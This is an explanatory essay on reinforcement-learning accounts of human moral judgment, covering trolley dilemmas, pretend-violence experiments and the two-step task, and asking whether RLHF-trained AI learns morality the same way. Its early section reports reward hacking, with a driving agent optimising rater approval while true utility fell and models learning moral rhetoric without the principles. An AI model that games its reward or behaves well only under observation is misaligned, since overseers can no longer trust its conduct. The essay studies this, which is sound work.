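# Reinforcement learning in human moral judgment, and whether reward-trained AI learns morality the same way

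## The parity reply and the learning theory behind it

Reinforcement learning is learning which actions to take from the rewards and punishments that follow them. Psychologists first studied it in animals, computer scientists turned it into a family of algorithms, and neuroscientists now use those algorithms to model how people choose. Since the early 2010s, some of these researchers have used the models to explain moral judgment. They hold that people judge a kind of action partly by the value that past rewards and punishments have attached to it. On this view, hitting someone seems wrong partly because hitting people has had bad results before.

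AI developers also use reward to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, including its answers to moral questions, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. So some of the moral dispositions of both children and chatbots may come from reward, and people draw opposite conclusions from this comparison.

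### The objection

A moral reason is a fact that counts morally for or against an act, such as the fact that it would hurt someone. The objection to reward-trained AI is that it may respond to whatever accompanied reward rather than to moral reasons.

The same thing can happen in a family. A four-year-old boy hits his younger sister when they quarrel over toys. When she cries, a parent in the next room hears and scolds him, and after some weeks he stops. The moral reason not to hit her is that it hurts her. But he was scolded only when a parent was near enough to hear, so having a parent in earshot is a reward correlate, meaning a feature that went along with reward (or here, punishment) during learning but is not itself the moral reason. As long as a parent stays in earshot, the boy's conduct doesn't show whether he has learned the moral reason or the correlate. The difference shows when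 both parents are out in the garden and can't hear.

People who rate a language model's answers are in much the same position as the parents. They see some text and reward what looks right to them. According to *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), answers that invoke human rights, universal principles and minimising harm earn high ratings, so the model likely learns to talk that way about moral dilemmas, whether or not it has internalised the principles. *CORDA* (2026), a benchmark for moral reasoning, makes a similar point about safety training, which teaches models to avoid outputs that resemble harm. A model that reliably declines to endorse killing may look safe without being able to reason through a hard trade-off.

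These arguments concern what the incentives allow. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) measures what happened in one case, using simulated driving. Human raters were meant to teach a driving agent a utilitarian objective, on which only outcomes count, but they rewarded choices that looked heroic. Past a certain point in training, the scores from the reward model (a program that learns to predict the raters' preferences) levelled off near their ceiling while the true utility of the agent's choices kept falling. The agent learned what the raters rewarded instead of what the designers had set out to teach, though a critic of utilitarianism could argue that the raters were rewarding something of real moral weight.

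Better imitation of human verdicts would not obviously help. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) argues by analogy that a system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, including the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. In *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models*, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) use the term "facsimile problem" for the general difficulty that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding.

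If reward and reason went together in training, good behaviour in training doesn't show which of them the system follows. The parity reply is an objection to a stronger claim, that a system which learned by reward cannot be responding to reasons, because reward is the real explanation of what it does.

### The parity reply

The reply points out that people learn from reward too. Set out in steps, it runs:

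1. People acquire at least part of their moral sensitivity through reinforcement learning.
2. That part of their sensitivity is, at least sometimes, responsiveness to moral reasons.
3. So learning a capacity through reward does not by itself stop it from being responsiveness to moral reasons.
4. Some AI systems acquire their moral dispositions through reinforcement learning.
5. So the fact that an AI learned from reward does not by itself show that it fails to respond to moral reasons.

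The parity reply works only if the same part of human moral psychology is both a product of reward and a response to reasons. Its second premise must therefore say more than that people respond to moral reasons, which almost everyone grants. Suppose a person's gut aversion to hitting comes from childhood punishment, but their ability to respond to reasons comes from something else, such as sympathy or argument. That person would both learn from reward and respond to reasons, but would still be no precedent for a machine trained on reward. Experiments can test the first premise, but the second also depends on what counts as responding to a reason.

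The comparison with people can be made in three strengths. The weakest is the *origin claim* (step 3), that being learned through reward does not by itself disqualify a capacity. One good human example would establish this, but it would not show how any actual AI system behaves. The *mechanism claim* adds that people and reward-trained AI acquire their moral sensitivity by the same kind of learning. Establishing that takes evidence about both, and a decision about what counts as "the same kind", since two learners might correct their errors by the same rule but get their rewards from sources as different as a sister's tears and a rater's score. The strongest is the *sensitivity claim*, that the resulting moral sensitivity is the same in people and in AI and holds up in new cases. This does not follow from the mechanism claim, because learners who use the same method on different examples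 can reach different ideas.

"Parity reply" is a label for this pattern of argument, not the name of a published thesis, but several authors have come close to it. The closest is Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*. Railton notes that systems that learn from large bodies of text pick up grammatical structure that no one programmed into them. He thinks similar general-purpose learning might let artificial systems extract the ethically relevant structure of situations from human interaction, and that people might come by their own ethical intuitions in a similar way, though he calls the proposal speculative. The learning he describes is mostly prediction. An infant forms expectations about the people around it, notices when those expectations fail, and builds a model of what others want and believe. Reward has a much smaller part, so Railton supports a parity between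 human and artificial learners, but not quite the one that a defender of RLHF needs.

*Possibilities and challenges in the moral growth of large language models* (2025) comes closer to the mechanism claim. It finds similarities between the moral growth of language models under RLHF and the American pragmatist John Dewey's account of human moral development. The similarity to Dewey's theory is suggestive, but it is not yet evidence about how children learn. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *How the evaluative nature of the mind might help* presents a related idea from the philosopher Julia Haas, who sees reward and value as common ground between minds and machines.

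Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, takes the comparison in the other direction, arguing that if this kind of learning rules out responsibility in machines, and people turn out to be built the same way, it rules out responsibility in people too. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar judges that current models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, but leaves open whether moral reasoning learned through reinforcement is the right kind of moral knowledge.

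### How reward changes a stored value

The theory behind the first premise needs only a few terms. A *state* is the situation the learner is in, and an *action* is something the learner can do there. A *reward* is a number for how good or bad the result was, and punishments are negative rewards. The *reward function* assigns these numbers to results. A *policy* is the learner's disposition to choose particular actions in particular states (for a language model, particular words after particular text). For the boy, the state is a quarrel over a toy, the actions include hitting and walking away, and a scolding can be a reward of −1.

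The learner also keeps an estimate, made in advance, of how well an action will turn out. This is the action's *value*, written Q. After each try the learner corrects it:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here r is the reward that actually arrived, and r − Q is the *prediction error*, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error goes into the correction. Suppose the boy starts with no expectation about hitting, so that Q = 0, and let α = 0.2. Three scoldings then have this effect:

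| Scolding | Value before | Prediction error | Correction | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.16 | −0.36 |
| 3 | −0.36 | −0.64 | −0.128 | −0.488 |

Each scolding teaches him less than the one before because he already expects more of it. After ten scoldings, the value would be about −0.89, and further scoldings would bring it closer to −1 without reaching it.

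Modellers often use a formula called softmax to turn values into behaviour. It makes the probability of an action rise smoothly with its value. In the simplest case, the boy can either hit or walk away, and walking away has a value of 0. The probability of hitting is then e^(βQ) / (e^(βQ) + 1), where β sets how strongly the values affect his choice. With β = 3, he hits half the time at first and about 19 per cent of the time after three scoldings.

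If the boy hits his sister a fourth time while his parents are in the garden, no one scolds him, so r = 0 and the value rises from −0.488 to about −0.39. His sister hurts just as much as before, but her pain changes the stored value only if it changes the reward. If her crying is itself unpleasant to him, say as bad as a scolding, then r = −1 and the value drops to about −0.59 even with no parent there. The update rule is the same in both cases, but the different reward functions change what the boy ends up avoiding.

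What the boy learns also depends on how he divides up situations. If "quarrel with a parent near" and "quarrel with no parent near" are separate states, he can hold a separate value for hitting in each, and behave well in one and badly in the other indefinitely. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, note that a learner may store its values either in a look-up table or in a function approximator, which is a formula that computes a value from the features of a situation. A table gives no guidance in a state the learner has never met, while a function approximator can use the features that state shares with earlier ones. Its guidance then depends on which features the learner has credited for past outcomes.

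Prediction error also helps determine which features a learner associates with punishment. Once one feature fully predicts the punishment, no error remains, so the learner doesn't come to associate the punishment with features that appear later. Psychologists call this blocking. It can prevent superstitions about irrelevant cues, but it can also keep a learner from picking up the moral reason. If the boy already expects a scolding whenever a parent is near, scoldings will do little to teach him that pain matters.

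So far the punishment has followed the act at once. Often it comes several steps later, and *temporal-difference learning* deals with the delay by treating the value of the next step as if it were part of the reward:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s and a are the present state and action, s′ and a′ are the next ones, and γ is a discount factor, between 0 and 1, applied to what comes later. Suppose hitting has a value of −0.488 from earlier quarrels, and today, for the first time, a quarrel begins with the boy snatching a toy. He isn't scolded for snatching, but he goes on to hit, so with γ = 1 the value of snatching moves from 0 to 0.2 × (−0.488), or about −0.098. With repetition, the bad value can pass back further, to whatever usually comes before the snatching, and the boy may become uneasy about an act that nobody has ever punished directly.

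Brains seem to do something similar. In recordings from monkeys, neurons that release dopamine at first fired when juice arrived. As the animals learned that a visual cue predicted the juice, the neurons began to fire at the cue and stopped responding to the juice.

### Planning and reflex

The learning described so far is *model-free*. The learner stores a value for each action based on past results, without representing why the action was good or bad. Kool and colleagues trace the idea to the "law of effect", by which actions that led to reward become more likely. Model-free learning makes choosing quick because the learner only looks up stored values, but it is inflexible because the learner has to relearn those values when the world changes.

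In *model-based* learning, by contrast, the learner builds a causal model of the world and chooses actions by the outcomes the model predicts. Kool and colleagues illustrate the difference with the journey home from work. A person can take the usual road out of habit, but if their partner has asked for toilet paper, they have to remember the errand and plan a route past the shop. If a road is closed, a planner can update that part of the model and work out a new route without weeks of new experience. Planning takes time and mental effort, which is why people do not do it for everything.

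A planner rates an action by its expected value, found by multiplying the reward of each possible result by its probability and adding these up. Suppose getting the toy is worth 0.3 to the boy, a scolding is worth −1, and there is an even chance that a parent will hear. Hitting is then worth 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so he holds back. When he sees his parents walk out to the garden, the chance of a scolding falls to zero, and he can work out without further experience that hitting is now worth 0.3.

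The distinction between model-free and model-based learning does not match the distinction between blind conditioning and responding to moral reasons. The boy in the example plans well, but he takes account of the scolding and not of his sister's pain. If his reward function also counted her pain at −1, and the blow had a 90 per cent chance of hurting her, the expected value of hitting her with the parents away would be 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. A learner can use a causal model to predict what will happen, but whether it cares about her pain depends on its reward function.

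Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, adds a third kind of control, the *Pavlovian response*. This is a built-in tendency to approach good prospects and withdraw from bad ones, whether or not doing so helps. People can learn from experience which things signal trouble, but the tendency to draw back from them is fixed. One common form is freezing, which Crockett regards as a sensible default when some of the available actions might end badly.

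The reflex can also interrupt planning. Crockett treats thinking through a plan as a series of internal actions, which the prospect of something bad can cut short. Someone considering whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth may imagine the friend's reaction and stop there, without weighing the good that telling the truth might do. Crockett calls this pruning the decision tree, and it happens even when the better outcome would come right after the unpleasant step.

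Crockett notes that in many computational accounts, the model-based, model-free and Pavlovian values for an action are added together, and softmax turns the sum into the probability of choosing that action. The systems also train one another. A person can attach a bad value to an act without having done it, by imagining its consequences or hearing a parent describe them. Otherwise the theory would have trouble explaining why people who have never pushed anyone off a bridge are so averse to the idea when they encounter it in trolley dilemmas.

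### The devaluation test

The standard way to tell whether an animal is acting on a stored value or on a prediction is to change what the outcome is worth and see whether its behaviour changes too.

Experimenters keep a rat hungry and train it to press a lever for food. Then they take it out of the apparatus, feed it until it loses interest in food, and immediately put it back. A rat that planned would leave the lever alone, because pressing leads to food it no longer wants. Rats do this under some conditions, but under others they go back to pressing. Their training history affects which they do, and Kool and colleagues describe continued pressing after overtraining, called insensitivity to devaluation, as a hallmark of habit.

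A model-free account explains why the rat keeps pressing. The stored value of pressing summarises how well it has gone and contains no information about the food. A large meal therefore makes the food worth less without changing the stored value, which only new experience can lower. If that value starts at 1 and each press now brings a result worth 0, the update with α = 0.2 lowers it over three presses to 0.8, then 0.64, then 0.512. The continued pressing shows that whatever the rat had learned about the food was not governing its behaviour under those conditions, though the rat may still have known that the lever produces food.

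Stored moral values could lead to the same sort of mistake. A person might recoil from an act even when what made it harmful is gone, a possibility that experiments with pretend violence set out to test. The opposite error, failing to avoid an act that has become harmful, may be more worrying. If offering guests peanuts has always gone well, a purely model-free host would keep offering them, even to a guest who has just mentioned an allergy.

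### Reasons-responsiveness

*Reasons-responsiveness* is the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, including in new situations. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) divides the moral version into three abilities. The agent has to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as considerations for or against acting, and change its decisions accordingly. In Semler's example, Aleks can take a quick path home that would injure a bystander or a slower one that would injure nobody. Aleks must notice that the injury is morally significant, count it against the quick path, and be able to choose differently if the facts were different. A person may have one of these abilities and lack another, for example by knowing that causing pain counts against an act but being poor at reading pain in a face. Lazar separates knowing which acts the reasons support from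 being disposed to do them, and observes that either can exist without the other.

An experimenter can test for Semler's last ability with a moral version of the devaluation test, leaving the learner's history alone, changing the facts that bear on the act, and watching whether the decision changes. But the boy who starts hitting once his parents are outside has also adjusted to a changed fact. To find out what he has learned, the experimenter has to vary the reason (whether the blow would hurt) separately from the correlate (whether a parent can hear). One could watch whether he swings a soft pillow when a parent is listening, and whether he hits hard when nobody is around. Language models allow similar checks. *Discerning What Matters* describes 2022 work in which researchers flipped older models' ethical verdicts by rewording a case while keeping its moral content, which shows that those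 verdicts depended partly on the wording.

Some philosophers would not accept any pattern of answers as proof that a language model recognises reasons. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models neither evaluate reasons nor recognise them as reasons, because statistical correlations govern everything they produce. Keshet concludes that they fail to meet even compatibilist standards for agency, under which an action that has causes can still be free if the process behind it responds to reasons. Semler requires less, holding that an agent recognises a reason if the information works as a reason when the agent evaluates its options, even if the agent is not conscious. Keshet and Semler disagree over whether a learned statistical process could ever give information that role, and a list of the rewards that shaped the process does not settle the question.

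## Pretend shootings and the trolley problem

A moral version of the devaluation test has to remove the harm from a harmful act and leave the rest of the act unchanged. Stage violence comes close to this, because an actor who draws a rubber knife across a colleague's throat makes almost the same movement as a murderer but knows the blade can't cut. If people dislike cutting throats only because they expect it to cause injury, using the rubber knife should not bother them.

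### Five harmless attacks

*Simulating Murder* (Cushman, Gray and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment of this kind with 108 volunteers. One group carried out pretend attacks on a research assistant. They hit him on the shin with a hammer (he wore a plastic pipe under a fake trouser leg), smashed a rubber hand at the end of his sleeve with a rock, fired a heavy metal replica handgun at his face and drew a rubber knife across his throat. They also smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. Before each act, the experimenter explained that it was pretend and would do no harm, then left the room for a minute while the volunteer held the hammer or the gun and thought about using it.

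Another group watched someone else do the same five things. The remaining volunteers made similar movements that didn't look like attacks. They hammered at an imaginary nail, cracked a rubber nut with a rock, sprayed an imaginary plant, sliced a cardboard loaf and knocked the dust out of a hand broom.

The researchers measured how far each person's blood vessels narrowed, a reaction that often accompanies stress. Narrower vessels resist the flow of blood, and one can estimate the resistance by dividing average blood pressure by the volume the heart pumps each minute and multiplying by 80. The average changes in resistance were:

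| Group | While thinking about the act | Just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Performed the attacks | 75 | 47 |
| Watched the attacks | 34 | 10 |
| Made harmless movements | 29 | −28 |

The performers reacted significantly more than either of the other groups. The gap appeared in the first minute of waiting, before anyone had swung or watched anything. In that minute, resistance rose by about 90 in the people who were going to perform an attack and by about 30 in everyone else.

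Cushman and colleagues conclude that part of the aversion to pretend violence comes from performing the act. If people were upset only because they imagined real injuries, watching should have been about as upsetting as performing, since watchers would imagine the same injuries.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. The study lost physiological data from 33 people because of faulty equipment and other problems, which left about 25 in each group, and individuals varied a great deal. Performers and watchers reported equally bad moods, so the case for a special aversion to performing rests on the blood vessel measurements. A person about to hammer someone's shin may also worry about missing the pipe, which a watcher has less reason to do.

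### What a stored value explains

Suppose the boy who hit his sister grows up, still has a stored value of −0.488 for hitting people, and volunteers for this experiment. If he is a model-free learner, he applies that value to swinging a hammer at the leg. The value comes from three old scoldings and doesn't take into account that the leg is a plastic pipe, so the blow feels bad to him. If he is a model-based learner, he works out what the blow will do. The chance of an injury is zero, and zero times −1 is zero, so he has no reason to recoil.

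Most people seem to do both. If the values add up, and obliging the experimenter is worth 1 to him, swinging the hammer has a total value of 1 − 0.488 = 0.512. Under the softmax formula with β = 3, he swings it about 82 per cent of the time, even though he dislikes doing so. This is roughly what happened in the laboratory, where only one volunteer refused every act.

By the same arithmetic, each harmless blow counts as a new result of 0, so hammering the same plastic shin repeatedly should weaken the aversion, from −0.488 to about −0.16 after five blows and to very little after fifty. Cushman and colleagues found no significant difference between earlier and later acts, but their experiment could not test this prediction because each volunteer did five different things once each.

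The moral reason not to hammer a shin is that it hurts. In the pretend version nobody is hurt, and the volunteer knows it, yet the aversion remains. It seems to respond to the look and feel of the blow, which ordinarily correlate well with reward because such blows usually do hurt someone. This is awkward for the parity reply, which requires some part of moral psychology to be both a product of reward and a response to reasons. The aversion is the part that looks most like a product of reward, and it persisted when the reason for it was gone. The volunteers themselves understood that nobody would be hurt, or they would presumably have refused to fire the gun.

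A stored value can also fail to respond to real harm. Cushman and colleagues suggest that signing a torture order or pressing the button that releases a bomb may not trigger the aversion, because neither looks nor feels like the acts that usually make people cry out.

These results don't show that the volunteers learned their aversion. Nobody measured their past experience, and an inborn aversion to striking human bodies could have produced the same readings. Cushman and colleagues favour the psychologist James Blair's idea that acts become aversive by being paired with a victim's distress. But few of the volunteers had probably ever shot anyone, so the theory works only if people can also acquire stored values secondhand.

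### The switch and the footbridge

In 2013 Cushman used the distinction between stored values and planning to explain the trolley problem, two cases philosophers have argued over since the 1960s. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would turn the trolley, but about 90 per cent think it wrong to push the man, although both actions kill one person to save five.

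An earlier theory, from the psychologist Joshua Greene, held that pushing someone provokes an emotional reaction that overrides calculation. Ayars (2016) explains in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* that Cushman thought this contrast between emotion and calculation too crude. People who calculate that five is more than one also care about saving the five, so both options carry emotional weight. Cushman proposed that the options differ in what the value attaches to. Model-free learning attaches *action-based value* to an act itself, such as pushing, while model-based learning attaches *outcome-based value* to the act's expected result, such as a death.

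If each death counts as −1, intervening scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5, so a planner prefers to intervene in both the switch and footbridge cases, by a margin of 4. Throwing a switch has no particular history of going badly, so in the switch case people choose the option with fewer deaths. Pushing people has often led to tears and scoldings, so it has a negative stored value that conflicts with the planner's preference. This would explain why people reject pushing and also why they find the footbridge case hard.

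On this scale, though, a stored value of −0.488 could not outweigh a margin of 4. The theory has to assume that people's aversion to pushing is much stronger than that, or that they give deaths in a story less weight than the scale does. It doesn't specify how much the aversion counts relative to deaths, so it explains the direction of the difference between the cases better than its size.

The theory explains why bodily force matters so much. Pushing, punching, kicking and slapping most reliably make someone cry, and people do all of them with their own muscles. A learner who stores negative values for those acts will seem to follow a rule against using personal force without having learned one.

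But bodily force cannot be the whole explanation. Crockett discusses a trapdoor case, in which a switch drops the man off the bridge and into the trolley's path. The bystander only flips a switch, but people judge this worse than turning the trolley onto a side track, though less bad than pushing. In the trapdoor case the man's death is a means, because the plan needs his body to stop the trolley. The death of the man on the side track is a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if he weren't there.

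Cushman explains this with hierarchical learning, in which a learner stores values for choosing goals as well as for making movements. Making a sandwich, for example, involves getting cheese, which involves opening the fridge. A model-free learner can treat "making a sandwich" as the state and "choose to get cheese" as the action, and learn that this choice tends to work out well. In the same way, people who have chosen "harm a person" as a step towards something else have usually met with distress and reprimands, so the choice acquires a bad value. Pushing the man or opening the trapdoor requires choosing that subgoal, whereas turning the trolley requires only the subgoal "divert the trolley", which has no history of such reactions.

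| Case | What the bystander does | The one death is | Bad stored values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Turns the trolley onto a side track | A side effect | None |
| Trapdoor | Flips a switch that drops a man onto the track | A means | "Harm a person" |
| Footbridge | Pushes a man onto the track | A means | "Harm a person" and pushing |

The theory also needs these abstract values to explain other cases. Ayars points out that people haven't learned to associate the movement of slipping something into a drink with bad outcomes. So if they object to poisoning one person to save five, the bad value must belong to a description such as "poison a person" or "kill a person".

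People also tend to think it worse to cause harm than to let it happen, such as pushing a swimmer under rather than failing to throw a drowning swimmer a rope. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014), in *Bad Actions or Bad Outcomes?*, argue that this is because an action has features that a learner can connect with a victim's distress, while doing nothing has no features of its own. This explanation needs an extra assumption, because the update rule can store a value for doing nothing just as it can for anything else, and parents scold children for failing to share or say thank you. The brain's separate pathways for promoting and suppressing actions may make it easier to learn "don't push" than "don't just stand there", but the algorithm alone does not produce the difference.

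### Crockett's reflex

In the same year, Crockett agreed that stored values contribute to these judgments but argued that Pavlovian responses also play a large part. Pushing a man off a bridge brings to mind screams and gore, and this unpleasant prospect tends to suppress action of any kind. Flipping a switch is less unpleasant to imagine, so the urge to hold back is weaker. Because the reflex favours doing nothing, it could also help explain why people are more lenient about letting harm happen than about causing it.

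Crockett explains the distinction between means and side effects by pruning, the tendency to stop thinking through a plan once it leads to something bad. Suppose the five lives saved count as 5 and the one death as −1, so that either plan would be worth 4 without pruning. Suppose also that pruning cuts the weight of everything on an unpleasant branch to a fifth. In the switch case, the death is on its own branch, so pruning shrinks only the death, to −0.2, and turning the trolley is worth 4.8. In the trapdoor case, the five survive only because the man dies, so their survival lies further along the same branch as his death. Pruning shrinks both, and the plan is worth a fifth of 4, or 0.8.

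Crockett cites evidence that raising serotonin, a chemical messenger linked to the prediction of unpleasant events, makes people less willing to accept harm to one person for the sake of several. Stress, which shifts control from planning towards habit, has a similar effect. These findings suggest that planning competes with a more automatic process, but they do little to show whether that process is mostly learned or mostly reflex.

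That matters for the parity reply because Crockett's reflex is not learned. The more of the footbridge judgment it explains, the less of that judgment comes from reinforcement.

### Does the aversion affect judgment?

Miller and colleagues tested whether people draw on these aversions when they judge right and wrong. They asked people how much it would upset them to do harmless things that look violent, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife whose blade retracts, and to see others in pain, such as someone stepping on broken glass. They compared both sets of ratings with how wrong the same people thought it was to harm one person to save several.

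| Comparison | People | Aversion to acts and wrongness | Aversion to outcomes and wrongness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings just before the dilemmas | 330 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Ratings two to three years after the dilemmas | 93 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Separate groups for acts and outcomes | 146 | 0.49 | 0.15 |

The numbers are correlations, where 0 means the ratings were unrelated and 1 means they rose together perfectly. In the first comparison, the two aversions predicted judgment equally well. But answering questions about stabbing and then reading about a stabbing might make anyone's answers more consistent. When the researchers separated the two tasks by years, or hid the key questions among many others, only the aversion to acts still predicted judgment reliably.

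People can care about suffering without it showing in their overall judgments, because dilemmas like these have suffering on both sides. Someone who hates suffering has a reason to spare the one and a reason to save the five. Reynolds and Conway (2018), in *Not just bad actions*, tested this with 558 people, using a method that separately estimates how strongly a person leans towards rejecting harm and towards getting the best overall outcome. With the usual measure, they got the same result as Miller and colleagues. With the separate estimates, they found that people who were more upset by suffering leaned further in both directions, and that these leanings had cancelled out in the usual measure.

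In another experiment, Miller and colleagues avoided the problem by putting only one life at stake. A terminally ill man asks someone to kill him, and the researchers listed 23 ways to do it, including pills, a pillow over the face and a shot to the head. One group of people rated how wrong each would be, another rated how much the man would suffer, and a third rated how upsetting it would be to act out the scene in a film, where nobody could get hurt. The suffering and acting ratings were almost uncorrelated. They predicted wrongness about equally well, and together they accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in wrongness between methods. So people seem to judge these killings by both their aversion to the act and their concern about the outcome.

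### Aversive acts that nobody thinks wrong

Ayars objects that people find many things aversive without thinking them wrong. In one of Ayars's examples, Sam goes to the same café every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers there. Sam expected a pleasant coffee, so the prediction error is very large, and he may never want to enter a café again. But he will not think that people drinking coffee are doing something immoral. The volunteers who smacked the doll against the table presumably didn't think they were doing wrong either.

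The café objection is hard for the theory's defenders to answer because a model-free value is a single number with no record of where it came from. They might say that Sam's aversion comes from danger to himself, while the aversion to hitting comes from other people's pain, but hitting and visiting the café have the same value, −0.488. If people treat one aversion as moral and the other as a personal dislike, they must be using some other information.

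Ayars considers a rule against intentionally harming others a likely candidate. People recognise that pushing the man breaks this rule, and their aversion to pushing may give the rule its force. Ayars cites a 2009 study by Greene and colleagues in which bodily force made people judge an action in a trolley case more harshly only if the harm was intentional. This suggests that the aversion matters only once people recognise the act as a certain kind of wrong.

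The theory can still be a partial explanation. Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, argue that people condemn what others do partly because of their own aversion to doing it. On this view, someone judging a killer imagines doing the killing and notices how bad it feels. Ayars replies that people who care a lot about rules such as "do not kill" might both condemn killing and dislike pretending to kill, without the dislike causing the condemnation. That could explain differences between people, but it doesn't explain as well why people thought the more aversive of the 23 ways of killing a dying man were worse, since "do not kill" forbids all of them equally.

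So aversion probably affects how wrong an act seems when people already see it as a moral matter. This makes the theory somewhat less appealing, because Cushman had hoped to explain the judgments without assuming that people represent complicated moral rules. It also complicates the parity reply, because if recognising a rule turns a dislike into a moral judgment, evidence that people learned the dislike from reward doesn't show that they learned the moral part that way.

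### Missing histories

If people learn their aversion to pushing, people with different histories should judge the footbridge case differently. In 2016, Ayars found no good evidence that they do. Children as young as three already condemn pushing the man. Boys hit and shove more than girls and see more violence on screens, and poorer people encounter more violence than richer people. Yet an online study of 8,778 people found little difference in judgment by sex, education or religion. Men were slightly more willing than women to accept the harm.

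One reply Ayars considers is that nearly everyone gets enough early experience to acquire the aversion. The learning rule supports this, because stored values level off. Going from ten scoldings to twenty would move the value of hitting only from about −0.89 to about −0.99, so someone scolded twice as many times would feel almost the same aversion.

The rule also undermines the comparison between boys and girls. A boy who often shoves people, and often gets the toy or a laugh, should have a less negative value for shoving than a girl who tried it twice and got into trouble both times. That would fit the slight difference between men and women. But the rule could also explain a difference in the opposite direction, so the explanation isn't worth much until someone measures how people's shoves turned out. Later experiments found that the results of moral choices can shift the choices people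 make next, but this falls well short of showing that childhood shoving taught people how to judge the footbridge case.

The evidence is weaker still for acts that people have only seen or heard about. Brain signals that track prediction errors are fainter when people watch someone else choose than when they choose for themselves, and some studies have not found these signals in observers at all. Ayars therefore calls the evidence for model-free learning by observation tentative.

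Cushman's theory also predicts that a typical way of harming someone should seem worse than an unusual way, even with the same contact and force, because only the typical way has a history of bad outcomes. In his example, pushing a man off the bridge with one's hands should seem worse than doing so with one's buttocks. As Ayars notes, the second version is also funny, which might itself soften people's judgment.

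No published study appears to have tested this prediction directly by asking people how wrong otherwise matched typical and atypical harms are. The closest attempt is an experiment by Dillon and Cushman, which Miller and colleagues described in 2014 as a manuscript in preparation and which seems never to have been published. Volunteers thought about typical pretend attacks, such as pulling the trigger of a gun, or odd versions of them, such as pulling the trigger with a piece of string or using a rope and pulley to drop a hammer on someone's foot. Their blood pressure rose more for the typical versions. This supports the prediction about aversion but does not show whether people would also judge the typical versions to be worse.

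The limited evidence on judgment points the other way. In the 2009 study by Greene and colleagues, people were just as likely to condemn pushing the man with a long pole as pushing him by hand, even though hardly anyone has experience with long poles. A defender could answer that a learner who uses a function approximator will extend the bad value of pushing to anything that resembles it. That is reasonable, but the theory then makes no prediction about typicality until someone specifies which features count as a resemblance. Ayars suggests another test, in which the man stands so close to the edge that a light nudge would topple him. Light nudges rarely hurt anyone, so their stored value should be mild, but Ayars suspects that people would condemn the nudge just as strongly.

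### Intended and foreseen harm

Ayars's remaining objection is that the theory has to explain why harm intended as a means gets a worse stored value than harm foreseen as a side effect. Cushman compares choosing "harm a person" with choosing "divert the trolley", and the first has certainly had worse results in the past. But someone who diverts the trolley also knows that it will kill the man on the side track.

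One way to do this is to say that model-free learning stores values for goals but not for foreseen side effects. Cushman and Adam Morris found in 2015 that people can store a value for aiming at a particular result, whichever button produces it. But people in their experiments both aimed at the result and foresaw it, so the findings can't show that the aim matters rather than the foresight. Miller and colleagues allow that values can attach to acts defined by their foreseen consequences. They also found that people who disliked stage violence tended to condemn cases in which harm was only a side effect (a correlation of 0.31), although the link was marginal once they controlled for age, sex and religiosity. Ayars points out that a learner that kept values for goals separate from values for side effects would also be at a disadvantage. Learning not to put its hand in a fire on purpose would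 not make it more careful when reaching into the fire for food.

Another way is to say that intended harm has turned out worse for people. The victim's injury can't make the difference, since the victim dies either way. Punishment might, because people blame a government more for bombing civilians deliberately than for killing them in an attack on a military target. Ayars doubts that children encounter enough cases like that. A child who pulls a toy from the bottom of a crowded shelf, knowing that everything else will fall and break, still gets into trouble. People excuse foreseen harm only when it is unavoidable and in proportion to some greater good, and such cases are rare in childhood. Ayars argues from examples, not from records of what parents punish, so a study of real reprimands could still support Cushman's account.

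Crockett's pruning account largely avoids the objection because it depends on where the death comes in the plan, not on whether anyone has been punished for similar plans. But it does little to support the parity reply, because if a built-in reflex makes people distinguish means from side effects, they did not learn that part of their moral judgment from reward.

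## Learning not to shock a stranger

Experiments on pretend violence measure aversions that people already have, so they can't show how people acquired them. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) studied the learning itself in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*. They gave volunteers choices that sometimes led to electric shocks, either for the volunteer or for a stranger. The volunteers didn't know at first which choices were harmful, so the researchers could track how each shock changed what people did next.

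They used a version of the *two-step task*, an experiment with two linked stages, designed to separate model-free from model-based learning.

### One trial

Suppose a volunteer called Ana chooses between two abstract images, A and B. A takes her to a blue zone about 70 per cent of the time and to a yellow zone about 30 per cent. B has the reverse odds. In either zone, she picks one of two further pictures and finds out whether it brings a shock. Ana has practised with the 70/30 odds, which never change, but each picture's risk of bringing a shock drifts, so she has to keep learning.

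On one trial Ana is choosing for the stranger. She picks image A, lands in the yellow zone by a rare transition, and the stranger gets a shock. If she is a model-free learner, she registers only that A ended badly, so next time she switches to image B. If she is a model-based learner, she reasons that the yellow zone is dangerous and that B usually leads there, so she stays with A.

The two kinds of learner disagree only after rare transitions:

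| Transition | Result | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Shock | Switches | Switches |
| Common | No shock | Stays | Stays |
| Rare | Shock | Switches | Stays |
| Rare | No shock | Stays | Switches |

Most people fall somewhere in between, and modellers describe them with a weighted average:

Q = ωQ(model-based) + (1 − ω)Q(model-free)

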